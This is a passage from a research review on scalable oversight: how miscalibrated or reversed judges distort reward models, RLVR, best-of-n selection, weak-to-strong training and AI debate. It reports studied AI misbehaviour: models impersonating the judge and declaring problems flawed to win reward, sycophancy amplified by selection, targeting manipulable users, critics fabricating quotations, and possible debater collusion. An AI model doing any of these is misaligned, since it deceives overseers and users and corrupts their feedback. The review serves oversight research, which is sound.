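Measure score and true quality in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose that both follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. Quality then equals ρ times the score plus a remainder that has nothing to do with the score and averages zero. Picking the highest-scoring answer raises the average score to the expected maximum of n draws but leaves the average remainder at zero. So

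expected quality of the pick = ρ × expected maximum of n draws.

| n | Score of the pick | Quality, ρ = 0.3 | Quality, ρ = 0 | Quality, ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | +0.31 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | +0.53 | 0 | −0.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | +0.70 | 0 | −0.70 |

With 16 draws and a correlation of 0.3, the average pick is at about the 70th percentile of answer quality. With a correlation of −0.3, it is at about the 30th percentile, so the user would be better off taking the model's first answer. The scores rise by the same amount whatever the correlation, so developers who track only the scores would see steady progress.

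### Training against a slightly reversed checker

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested what happens around zero discrimination. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program, rather than a person, approves or rejects each answer. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the program's verdicts at rates they chose. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

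| Right programs approved | Wrong programs approved | Discrimination | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | +0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | +0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | +0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

A discrimination of −0.1 was enough to destroy almost all of the model's ability. For each problem, the model wrote eight programs, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. When the checker approves wrong programs slightly more often, wrong programs are slightly more likely to end up above average, and each round of training makes them more common. Rad and colleagues show mathematically that the sign of discrimination determines the direction of training, while its size affects only the speed. (If a perfect checker's verdicts flip at a uniform rate η, its discrimination is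 1 − 2η, the same factor as for paired choices.)

The length limit may have contributed to the collapse. Programs that exceeded it automatically received no reward, and the researchers suspect that this lowered discrimination further as the model got worse and its answers got longer. They had also switched off the KL penalty. According to their analysis, a penalty would have stopped the model at some mixture of right and wrong answers, but with a reversed checker that mixture is always worse than the starting point.

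Two of the checkers had the same discrimination of +0.3, but the one that approved wrong programs did more harm than the one that rejected correct ones. This suggests that false approvals deserve more of an overseer's attention than false rejections. The checkers' errors in Rad and colleagues' study also did not depend on what the programs contained, whereas people's errors usually do.

### Choice blindness and corrupted preferences

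Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would notice if their preferences were reversed. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from the HH-RLHF dataset and sometimes had to explain their choice. On four of the 20 trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People did not object to 91% of these 200 swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it with faces and moral opinions.

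One participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the Moon and the Sun. The participant praised this other answer as specific and accurate.

Participants had already chosen when the swap took place, so a real annotation platform would have recorded their actual preferences. The 91% is therefore not the rate at which labels would be reversed. Nor did participants always adopt the substitute: their reasons clearly fitted it in only 21% of the swaps. In 34.5%, the reasons fitted the original choice, and in 35.5% they were too vague to fit either. The experiment shows that people are poor at catching a wrong record of their preferences, and perhaps that many of these preferences were weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels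 only 56.1% of the time.

To test how much label corruption a reward model can tolerate, Wu trained two models on the dataset's 160,800 pairs after randomly flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers halved at an estimated 16.3% corruption for the smaller model (86 million parameters) and 32.6% for the larger (2 billion). Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranked the same way as people had, hardly changed at first, falling by 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%.

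The flip-rate formula predicts that the signal halves when 25% of the labels are flipped, which lies between the two estimates. But the formula describes the distance from an even split, whereas Wu measured the reward gap. The two shrink at the same rate only for pairs on which judges are almost evenly divided. For a pair with P = 0.9, the gap halves at about 19%, and for more one-sided pairs it halves sooner. The smaller model's 16.3% is therefore compatible with the formula, but the larger model's 32.6% isn't, because the gap should halve by 25% for every pair. Wu suggests that larger models are more robust. The 32.6% estimate is also fairly uncertain, because it comes from a curve through five corruption rates, none of them between 30% and 50%.

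The formula also explains why accuracy barely moved. As long as η is below one half, the same answer in each pair is still preferred on average, so with unlimited data accuracy wouldn't fall. Smaller reward gaps do harm because the reward model's estimation errors are larger relative to them. Shrinking the gaps is not necessarily harmful in itself, since halving every reward leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

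Wu measured that harm with best-of-n selection, using 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on clean labels scored the picks. Selection with uncorrupted labels improved quality by 0.335 points on this model's scale, while selection with 50% corruption did not improve it. The scores from the corrupted reward models all rose as n grew, as the calculation above predicts. But the clean reward model was trained on the same human labels, so this test shows only the loss of the original signal, not whether the picks were correct.

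Wu didn't test rates above 50%, where the formula predicts a reversal. At 50%, the labels carried no signal, but the reward model's scores still rose with the length of the answer (a rank correlation of 0.39). A reward model trained on pure noise can therefore be biased, and if longer answers were wrong more often, it would be worse than random.

### A good judge who is reversed on some cases

Suppose labels flip 10% of the time on nine tenths of the questions and 80% of the time on the rest. The overall flip rate is only 17%. The reward would still favour the right answer on every question if those flips were spread evenly, but here it favours the wrong answer on one question in ten.

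The effect can be much more severe when the reversed cases are answers the model can choose to give. Suppose a question has one right answer and ten wrong ones, and the model starts by giving all eleven equally often. Judges prefer the right answer to nine of the wrong ones 60% of the time, but they prefer the tenth to the right answer 99% of the time. Across the ten comparisons, they favour the right answer 54% of the time, which is better than chance. But the tenth wrong answer gets a reward 4.6 points above the right one. Even gentle training, with β = 1, produces a model that gives this wrong answer 93% of the time and the right answer less than 1% of the time.

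The example works because rewards depend on the log-odds of preferences, so one lopsided error can outweigh many slight successes. Shapira and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and also prove that best-of-n selection raises the frequency of any behaviour that is common among the highest-scoring answers. As n grows, the judge's performance on ordinary answers matters less.

Selection may therefore help at first and then do harm. In the next table, 2% of a model's answers have a flaw that the judge strongly favors. These answers score four standard deviations above average, but their quality is two standard deviations below average. Among the other answers, score and quality have a correlation of 0.3. Across all answers, the correlation is about +0.12, so the judge is still better than random.

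| n | Picks with the flaw | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −0.04 |
| 4 | 8% | +0.13 |
| 16 | 28% | −0.17 |
| 64 | 73% | −1.26 |

A developer who tried this with four draws would find that it worked and might reasonably try more.

Shapira and colleagues looked for a real case of this in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They added a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions, or had the user challenge a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed got a higher average reward. Selecting from more answers made the model more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

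These reward models usually favoured true answers but favoured false ones on a large minority of prompts, and optimisation made answers more truthful on the first group and less truthful on the second. It is less clear whether the human raters favoured false answers as often, because a reward model can make mistakes that its raters didn't. The shift towards agreeing with the user should be small where a model already gives nearly the same answer whatever the user says, since there are then few agreeing answers to select.

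A model can also learn which judges to exploit. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. This would barely change an average over all users. Real people may be harder to classify than simulated ones, but a model that talks to millions of people would have far more feedback to learn from.

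Whether training exploits a checker's weakness depends on how easily the model finds it by chance. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one set of experiments with simple arithmetic, a checker wrongly approved any answer containing the word "python", and the model's success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the trigger was opening the answer with "Certainly" instead, the success rate levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) likewise finds that neither the overall error rate nor discrimination predicts well how systematic errors will affect training.

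This qualifies Rad and colleagues' result that the sign of discrimination decides the outcome. That holds when errors are random, but when they are systematic, a judge whose discrimination starts well above zero can still ruin the model, because discrimination changes as the outputs change. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an AI judge without an answer key approved 32% of wrong answers from weak models but 83% of those from strong ones. In another study, training with AI judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The rise in false approvals after RLHF suggests that human judges' discrimination may shift in the same way.

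### Do networks simply ignore wrong labels?

Some researchers doubt that biased ratings would do much harm, because neural networks can learn even when most of their training labels are wrong. For example, a network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. If the same is true of training on human ratings, biased raters should make a model slightly worse but not dangerous.

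The network tolerates these random labels because they are unrelated to what is in the picture, so they cancel out without the network identifying them as wrong. Twenty random labels spread over ten digits give each digit about two, so with the one correct label added, the correct digit still leads by about three to two. In a two-way choice, twenty coin tosses for every correct label would amount to a flip rate of about 48%, still just below half.

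Systematic errors in human ratings don't cancel out as more ratings are collected. If people labelled every 7 with a bar through it as a 1, a network trained on those labels would learn that barred sevens are ones, and more data labelled this way would only reinforce the error. Similarly, a reward model that predicts human ratings accurately must also predict their regular mistakes. Hiring more raters helps only if their mistakes differ. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which the reward model can learn.

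Experiments with RLVR broadly support this distinction. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test only slightly, to 72% from the 76% it reached with clean rewards. Flipping half prevented learning, as the formula predicts. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% were flipped, so even random flips can do more damage than the simple theory predicts.

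Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier work exaggerated this tolerance. One well-known experiment had trained a model on supposedly all-wrong answer keys, with little loss of accuracy. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those answers were correct. After they removed these, training on the remaining wrong answers gave 8% to 10% lower accuracy than training on clean data. The wrong answers came from the model they then trained, so it already tended to make these mistakes and easily earned rewards for repeating them.

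They also studied mistakes made by people. In a sample of 600 questions from a dataset for translating plain English into database queries, 62% had errors. Five models trained on the original sample were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on a corrected version.

These losses fall far short of a collapse. With answer keys that were entirely wrong, the model still did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. One likely reason is that a wrong key rewards a single wrong answer and still rejects thousands of others, so the checker isn't strongly reversed. The mistake in one problem's key is also usually little help in predicting the mistake in the next, so there may be no general rule for the model to learn. A preference for flattery or length can be learned as a general rule because it applies to almost any question.

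Wu's experiment shows that the effect of wrong labels depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Flipping a random 30% of the labels changed the smaller reward model's preference on 20% of test pairs. Flipping the same number among the closest pairs changed it on 40% and nearly destroyed the signal. Flipping the clearest pairs changed it on 23%. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. People are also most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so random flips probably understate the harm of human error.

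Some of a model's apparent tolerance for wrong feedback comes from what it learned in earlier training. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards improved one version of Qwen by 21.4 points on a mathematics test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Random rewards can't have taught the Qwen model the answers, but it had probably seen many of the problems in its earlier training. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of them word for word.

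### Do strong models copy a weak supervisor's mistakes?

If people are to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, it matters whether those systems copy their mistakes. Researchers study this by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The strong model often ends up more accurate than its supervisor, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain when this happens for a simple class of learners. They divide the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. The student copies the first part in full and filters out the second, so for the learners they focus on

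student's error = error with perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error it can represent,

where both errors are mean squared errors. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another. The only difference is whether the supervisors' largest error is one the student can represent.

This weakens the case that strong models will avoid copying human biases. A language model can easily represent a preference for long, confident or agreeable answers, so it would copy that preference. A more capable student can represent more, which lowers its error with perfect labels but also means it filters out less of the supervisor's error. However, the theory covers only linear learners. A large language model already contains a good deal of information about what is true, and training on weak labels may bring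 out that information instead of replacing it.

Other work finds that the improvement is unreliable. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, within its theoretical framework, training on biased weak labels does not lead to the right answer even with unlimited data. In one experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues found that the strong model often did worse than its weak supervisors when the data differed from what those supervisors had trained on. Their remedy, which learns how much weight to give each of several weak models, did over 30% better than the alternatives on such data.

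*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines a situation closer to the mixed case, in which a misleading cue works for most examples but fails for a minority group. Whether the student improves on its supervisor depends on how common the minority is in the data and how similar the student and supervisor are. Retraining the student on labels chosen by confidence helped considerably when the groups were very unequal in size, and it didn't require anyone to identify the minority examples.

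The supervisors in these studies were models, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to copy than people's. But Li and Cai identify a problem that applies to any supervisor. They construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, but the correct answers differ. The first supervisor's student is better than the supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. A developer can't tell which situation they are in from unlabelled data, however much they have, but they can tell from a limited number of correct labels.

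## Can debate work when the judge is systematically wrong?

In theory, debate can reach right answers with a judge who makes systematic mistakes, if those mistakes affect only a small share of questions and the right answer doesn't depend on any small group of questions. It can't make up for a judge who gets most questions wrong. The experiments provide less evidence on this, because nearly all of them tested judges who were better than random before the debate began.

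### An amplifier with a threshold

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell conjecture that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it. Debate would then amplify a judge's tendency to be right or wrong, much as majority voting does for a group in Condorcet's jury theorem. The honest debater helps a judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look. But if a judge has a strong confirmation bias, the surest way to win is to exploit it, so training would produce debaters who do that.

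Irving and Askell called this model "only intuition" and named two ways it could fail. The range of abilities between clear success and clear failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them.

The threshold need not coincide with chance level, because it depends on how arguments move the judge. Suppose a judge is right on a share p of questions before the debate, and the debate corrects a share a of the wrong verdicts but spoils a share b of the right ones. Accuracy afterwards is

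p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

A judge who is right 30% of the time before debate will be right 62% of the time after it if debate corrects half of the wrong verdicts and overturns a tenth of the right ones. If debate instead corrects a tenth of the wrong verdicts and overturns half of the right ones, a judge who starts at 70% will end at 38%. So a judge's accuracy before debate doesn't by itself determine whether they will be better than random after it.

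Debate can fail when the honest debater doesn't know what mistake the judge is making, as happened in an informal trial that Irving and Askell ran. Two experts in theoretical computer science debated whether two classes of problems are probably equal, and one of them lied. The layperson judging them misunderstood the question and so believed the liar. The honest expert didn't know what the layperson was thinking and never corrected the mistake, which would have been easy to fix. In a later debate on another topic, judges could interrupt with questions, and all of them identified the liar.

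Irving and Askell also argued that a proper test needs debaters who are good at winning. Even a poor judge looks good against inexperienced liars, but an AI system trained against the judge will have had practice. Most of the experiments below don't meet this condition.

### Small questions at the end of a long argument

Debate is supposed to turn a question the judge can't answer into one the judge can. Irving and Askell illustrated this with a game in which two players see a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. One player lies about the animal. They argue by drawing rectangles where they say an ear or a nose is, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel. Only the pixels are guaranteed to be true. The honest player can press the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions until one pixel shows who is right. In informal play, the honest player usually won.

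Theorists describe the same idea with an imaginary procedure, M, that would answer a hard question by splitting it into parts, splitting those parts again, and asking a person about the smallest ones. In his 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving calls this person the human oracle and writes it as a function

H: X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers and ΔY means that the person may answer the same question differently on different occasions. M is far too expensive to run. If every question splits into ten and the splitting goes ten levels deep, there are ten billion small questions at the bottom. In a debate, the two sides follow only the branch they disagree about, so the judge has to answer just a few.

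Debate can therefore go wrong in two places. The debaters might fail to reach the conclusion M would have reached, or M itself might reach a wrong conclusion because the person answers some of the small questions wrongly. In the second case, even flawless debating would lead to the same wrong conclusion, though with less work.

Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, mostly addresses failures by the debaters. In older protocols, a dishonest debater could split a false claim into so many plausible parts that an honest opponent couldn't find the flawed one in a reasonable time. In the new protocol, one AI system splits the claim and a second estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the second can cast doubt on the whole claim without locating the flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes the aim as reducing the risk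 of arguments that are persuasive but hard to evaluate.

This helps with a judge who gets lost in a long argument, but much less with one who understands the final question and still answers it wrongly. The theory assumes that the conclusion would still hold despite small errors in the answers, but a reversed answer is a large one.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Irving's post proposes a protocol for judges whose answers are sometimes reversed. It assumes that the human oracle is wrong on at most a share ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions those are. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it:

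1. Bob chooses a rule R that marks the questions on which he rejects the judge's answer.
2. The rule may mark at most a share ε of the questions in μ.
3. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob replaces the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
4. On all other questions, the judge's answer stands.

This rule protects against systematic errors. Suppose Alice's statement is false, and M would reject it if every small question were answered correctly. The judge is wrong on at most a share ε of the questions, so Bob can mark exactly those and put in the right answers, and Alice loses. Without the rule, she could have won by steering the debate toward questions the judge gets wrong.

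The drawback is that some true statements lose as well, because Bob can also use his allowance to replace right answers with wrong ones. Alice therefore needs an argument that holds up whichever answers he changes. Irving concludes that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

Suppose μ contains 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule 100 answers. An argument that depends on a chain of five particular answers will fail, because Bob needs to overrule only one of them. But if Alice has 101 lines of evidence, each sufficient by itself and none sharing a question with another, Bob has to leave at least one intact.

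The protocol therefore suits a judge who is generally reliable but gives the wrong answer on a few unknown questions. If the judge were wrong on most questions, ε would have to exceed one half. Bob could then overrule most of the judge's answers, and hardly any true statement would survive.

Even a small ε may let Bob overrule too much. One reader of the post imagined replacing the person with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will ever stop running. If the debate is about one particular program, Bob can overrule every answer that bears on it, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers about all programs. Alice then wins only if she can prove her case without the oracle. Many questions that people care about have this form. For example, whether a particular AI system has a hidden flaw may depend on a few facts about that system, and questions about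 those facts would be a tiny share of any broad set.

In practice, Bob's rule may also have to cover far more questions than anyone could list. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Developers would reset Cliff after every answer, so that his rejections can't depend on earlier ones, and test him on random questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would need to have worked out beforehand where the judge goes wrong, which Irving acknowledges could be very hard. It is also unclear what the protocol guarantees when the debaters have limited computing power, since Bob can then mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently.

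### Rare among which questions?

Whether debate can work depends on whether μ is the natural distribution of questions or the induced one, which trained debaters can concentrate on questions the judge tends to get wrong.

For example, suppose 1% of natural questions are odd. The judge gets 80% of the odd questions wrong but only 0.2% of the others, so the overall error rate is about 1%. The debaters then learn to take 95% of their questions from the odd group. The error rate on the questions that reach the judge is now 76%.

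If developers measure Bob's 1% allowance on natural questions, he can overrule the whole odd group. No claim about the odd group can then win, whether true or false, so the protocol is safe but useless for those questions. If developers instead measure the allowance on the induced distribution, Bob can overrule only 1% of the debaters' questions, while the judge is wrong about 76% of them. The protocol's assumption then fails, and false claims can win.

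Developers can observe the induced distribution by reading the questions that trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural distribution. In both cases, the limit on the judge's errors is an assumption, because developers can't tell from the questions alone how often the judge is wrong. If they measured the error rate with one set of debaters, the result might no longer hold after they changed ε or retrained the debaters, since either would change the questions.

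### Questions nobody has considered before

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about philosophy and AI risk, raised a related problem with Irving in an online discussion. Dai argued that debate might confront people with questions unlike any they have met, and that people handle such questions through philosophical reasoning, which is slow. A judge without enough time might give a confused answer, or a debater might find an input that works on people the way a jailbreak works on a chatbot.

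Irving broadly agreed. He hoped to find protocols that report uncertainty when a new class of questions is too far from familiar ones. If the important questions are all that unfamiliar and the debaters can't work back from them to familiar ones, he conceded, the method won't be competitive with less careful ways of using AI. He also suggested formalising parts of a subject. People could check a formal specification on questions they understand, and later debates could rely on it and need less human input.

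Dai doubted that anyone could check such a formalisation quickly, because formal theories of rational choice and of learning from evidence had looked good at first and philosophers later found serious flaws in them. Irving replied that these theories still work within limits, as Newtonian physics does, and that physicists saw signs of Newton's limits long before they had a better theory. A debate might likewise establish that a theory doesn't apply to a question, even if only the AI systems have a better one.

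Dai answered that people can't say exactly where their philosophical theories hold, and that they readily accept wrong ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. He thought human philosophy probably couldn't withstand much optimisation pressure. Irving accepted that his approach would limit what people could use AI for, but thought the limit might be tolerable unless competition between AI systems gives a decisive advantage to whoever ignores it.

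Much of this disagreement is about whether people can recognise when they can't judge a question reliably. Koriat's experiments with misleading general-knowledge questions are discouraging, because students were more confident when they were wrong. In a debate, one debater can warn the judge that a question is misleading, but the judge still has to believe the warning while the opponent argues that the question is ordinary.

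### Early experiments with human judges

Researchers first tested debate with people in every role. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that one- and two-turn debates about reading passages did not make judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates. According to *Arguing for the Truth*, the judges in that experiment could not read the passage and had to rely on the debaters' arguments and the excerpts they chose to reveal. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did.

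In 2024, Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about passages that the judges couldn't see. Human judges were right up to 88% of the time, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). They also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which is encouraging because training makes debaters more persuasive.

However, these judges were uninformed rather than misinformed. Someone who hasn't read a story has no strong reason to prefer the wrong answer, and a debater can supply the missing information by quoting the right paragraph. A further experiment in 2024 found more mixed results when the judges were AI models that could see everything the debaters saw.

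The comparison with consultancy also favoured debate. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time by design, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. Outside the laboratory, an AI adviser would usually defend the answer it had reached itself. If that answer were right 74% of the time, a judge who always believed the adviser would score 74%, and debate would have to beat that. The early design tests how easily a one-sided argument misleads people, but it exaggerates how much debate would improve on an ordinary AI adviser.

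### Judges with strong beliefs

Rahman and colleagues looked for judges who might be wrong in a particular direction. From 650 people, they selected 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges rated specific claims as true or false before and after an exchange with GPT-4o. In debate, two copies of the model argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question both. In consultancy, one copy argued for a side the researchers picked at random. Each format had 448 sessions.

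Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The next table shows which verdicts each format corrected and which it made wrong, based on the reported shares of judges who changed their answers.

| Judges and format | Right before | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64% | 43% | 13% | 71% |
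| Mainstream, consultancy | 63% | 42% | 36% | 56% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62% | 46% | 17% | 69% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59% | 49% | 25% | 64% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was that fewer judges abandoned right answers. It did not correct more mistakes. The damage was clearest when a consultant argued for the wrong answer to mainstream judges who had started with the right one. Only 39.5% of them kept it.

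Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges but only 4.7 for sceptics, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2). Debate improved both groups by about seven points, and its advantage was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy did them more harm.

The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of climate claims and reports a 4% to 10% advantage for debate over consultancy across the two topics. The gain on COVID-19 claims was about ten points, so the gain on climate claims was presumably smaller.

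Neither group was worse than random at the start, and the sceptics were only about two to four points behind the others. General scepticism is apparently a poor predictor of whether someone will misjudge a specific claim. For example, one claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks, which a sceptic could easily get right and a firm believer in masks could get wrong. The experiment is good evidence that debate helps people with strong opinions, but it doesn't show whether debate still helps when those opinions make most of their verdicts wrong.

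If debate corrected wrong verdicts and overturned right ones at the same rates as it did for the mainstream judges, it would raise a judge's accuracy from 30% to about 56%. But those rates may not apply to a judge who is systematically wrong. People often make the same mistake because the wrong answer has the more convincing arguments, and debate would probably correct fewer of those mistakes.

The experiment by Carro and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. Its main debate group started at 41.3% accuracy, although chance could explain that figure. According to the paper's title, people corrected their judgements through debate, but weaker AI models did not. In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, however, manipulative rhetoric swayed people even when an opponent argued back.

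### A critic worth listening to

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared debate with a stronger form of consultancy, using only AI judges. A stronger model, the proposer, solved programming problems or logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether its solution was right. In consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model, the critic, decided for itself whether the solution was right and argued for that view, so neither model had to defend a randomly assigned position.

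The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a judge's performance on right and wrong solutions. The last two columns of the table are approximate values derived from the error counts they published.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate (macro-F1) | False approval rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 70% → 47% | +0.26 → +0.52 |
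| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 49% → 22% | +0.50 → +0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 61% → 33% | +0.34 → +0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 42% → 42% | +0.51 → +0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 38% → 43% | +0.46 → +0.46 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. No judge was close to being worse than random, even in consultancy.

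The gain from debate for the Qwen3.5-35B judge was partly due to its instructions to be very sceptical. With simpler instructions, the judge did better in consultancy, and the gain fell to 7.3 points. When the researchers replaced this judge with a copy of the stronger model and kept the original instructions, the gain was only 3.3 points. So debate adds less when the judge can assess the solution on its own.

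Debate helped in the pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. These two conditions did not hold in the other two pairings. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking for 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but for only 16% to 31% when a critic took part. An AI model made these assessments from the transcripts and no human checked them, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop is too large to be explained by sampling error.

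In one successful debate, a program had to build a tree whose branches added up to a requested total. The critic pointed out that the program accepted totals too small for any tree. The judge then tried a tree with three points and a total of 3, found that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program. In one failed debate, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output when the input was 0. The judge wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for this input and approved the program with 99% confidence.

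In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal interpret the split as a capability threshold, above which debate helps and below which it doesn't. Some of their numbers fit this poorly. Opus 4.5 had the lowest discrimination at the start and gained the most, and Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about 13% of its puzzles alone, compared with 59% of the programming problems for the gpt-oss judge, though this comparison is rough because the puzzles were harder. If these results reveal a threshold, it seems to be whether the judge checks an objection, which is close to what Irving and Askell had in mind, but five pairings are too few to be sure.

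The same researchers had earlier seen debate raise a judge's false approval rate on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, to 90%, compared with 30% when the judge saw only the solution. They traced this result largely to errors in the ground truth. One task asked for a list of dates with both end dates included, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the official test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge's approval counted as false. An automated review found problems of some kind in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. Researchers need to rule out errors in the answer key before concluding that a judge is worse than random.

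### Training against the judge

These experiments measured verdicts but did not train the debaters to win them. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did, again with an AI judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed unchanged throughout training. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and voted on it eight times, and the model's reward was the share of favourable votes. In debate, the model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and received the remaining share of the votes as its reward.

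The baseline's accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, which is the pattern that makes approval dangerous as a reward. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, to write with false authority and to declare that problems were flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained some impersonation. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

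The initial improvement suggests that the judge started out better than random, because a reversed judge would have made the model worse from the beginning. By the end, the judge was probably favouring wrong solutions to some of the problems. Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between verdicts and correctness, which has the same sign as discrimination. This correlation declined steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer in debate.

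| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as reward | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The absolute gain is small. Accuracy also held steady after its peak, which matters more in practice because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

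The researchers got this result only after limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long texts and won almost every time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy then collapsed. They think strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something is added to counter it. Debate may do this, but it also introduces a second player that can exploit the judge.

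This got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy close to the level debate had reached with the ordinary judge. Replies had not helped in the code and logic experiments, perhaps because those judges were stronger or because nobody had trained the debaters.

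The solver can improve even when the critic is dishonest, because training only needs the judge to favour right solutions on balance. When the researchers told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver improved about as much as before. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a lying critic and keep only the solver after training. They also warn that debate requires both sides to try to win, so AI systems that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

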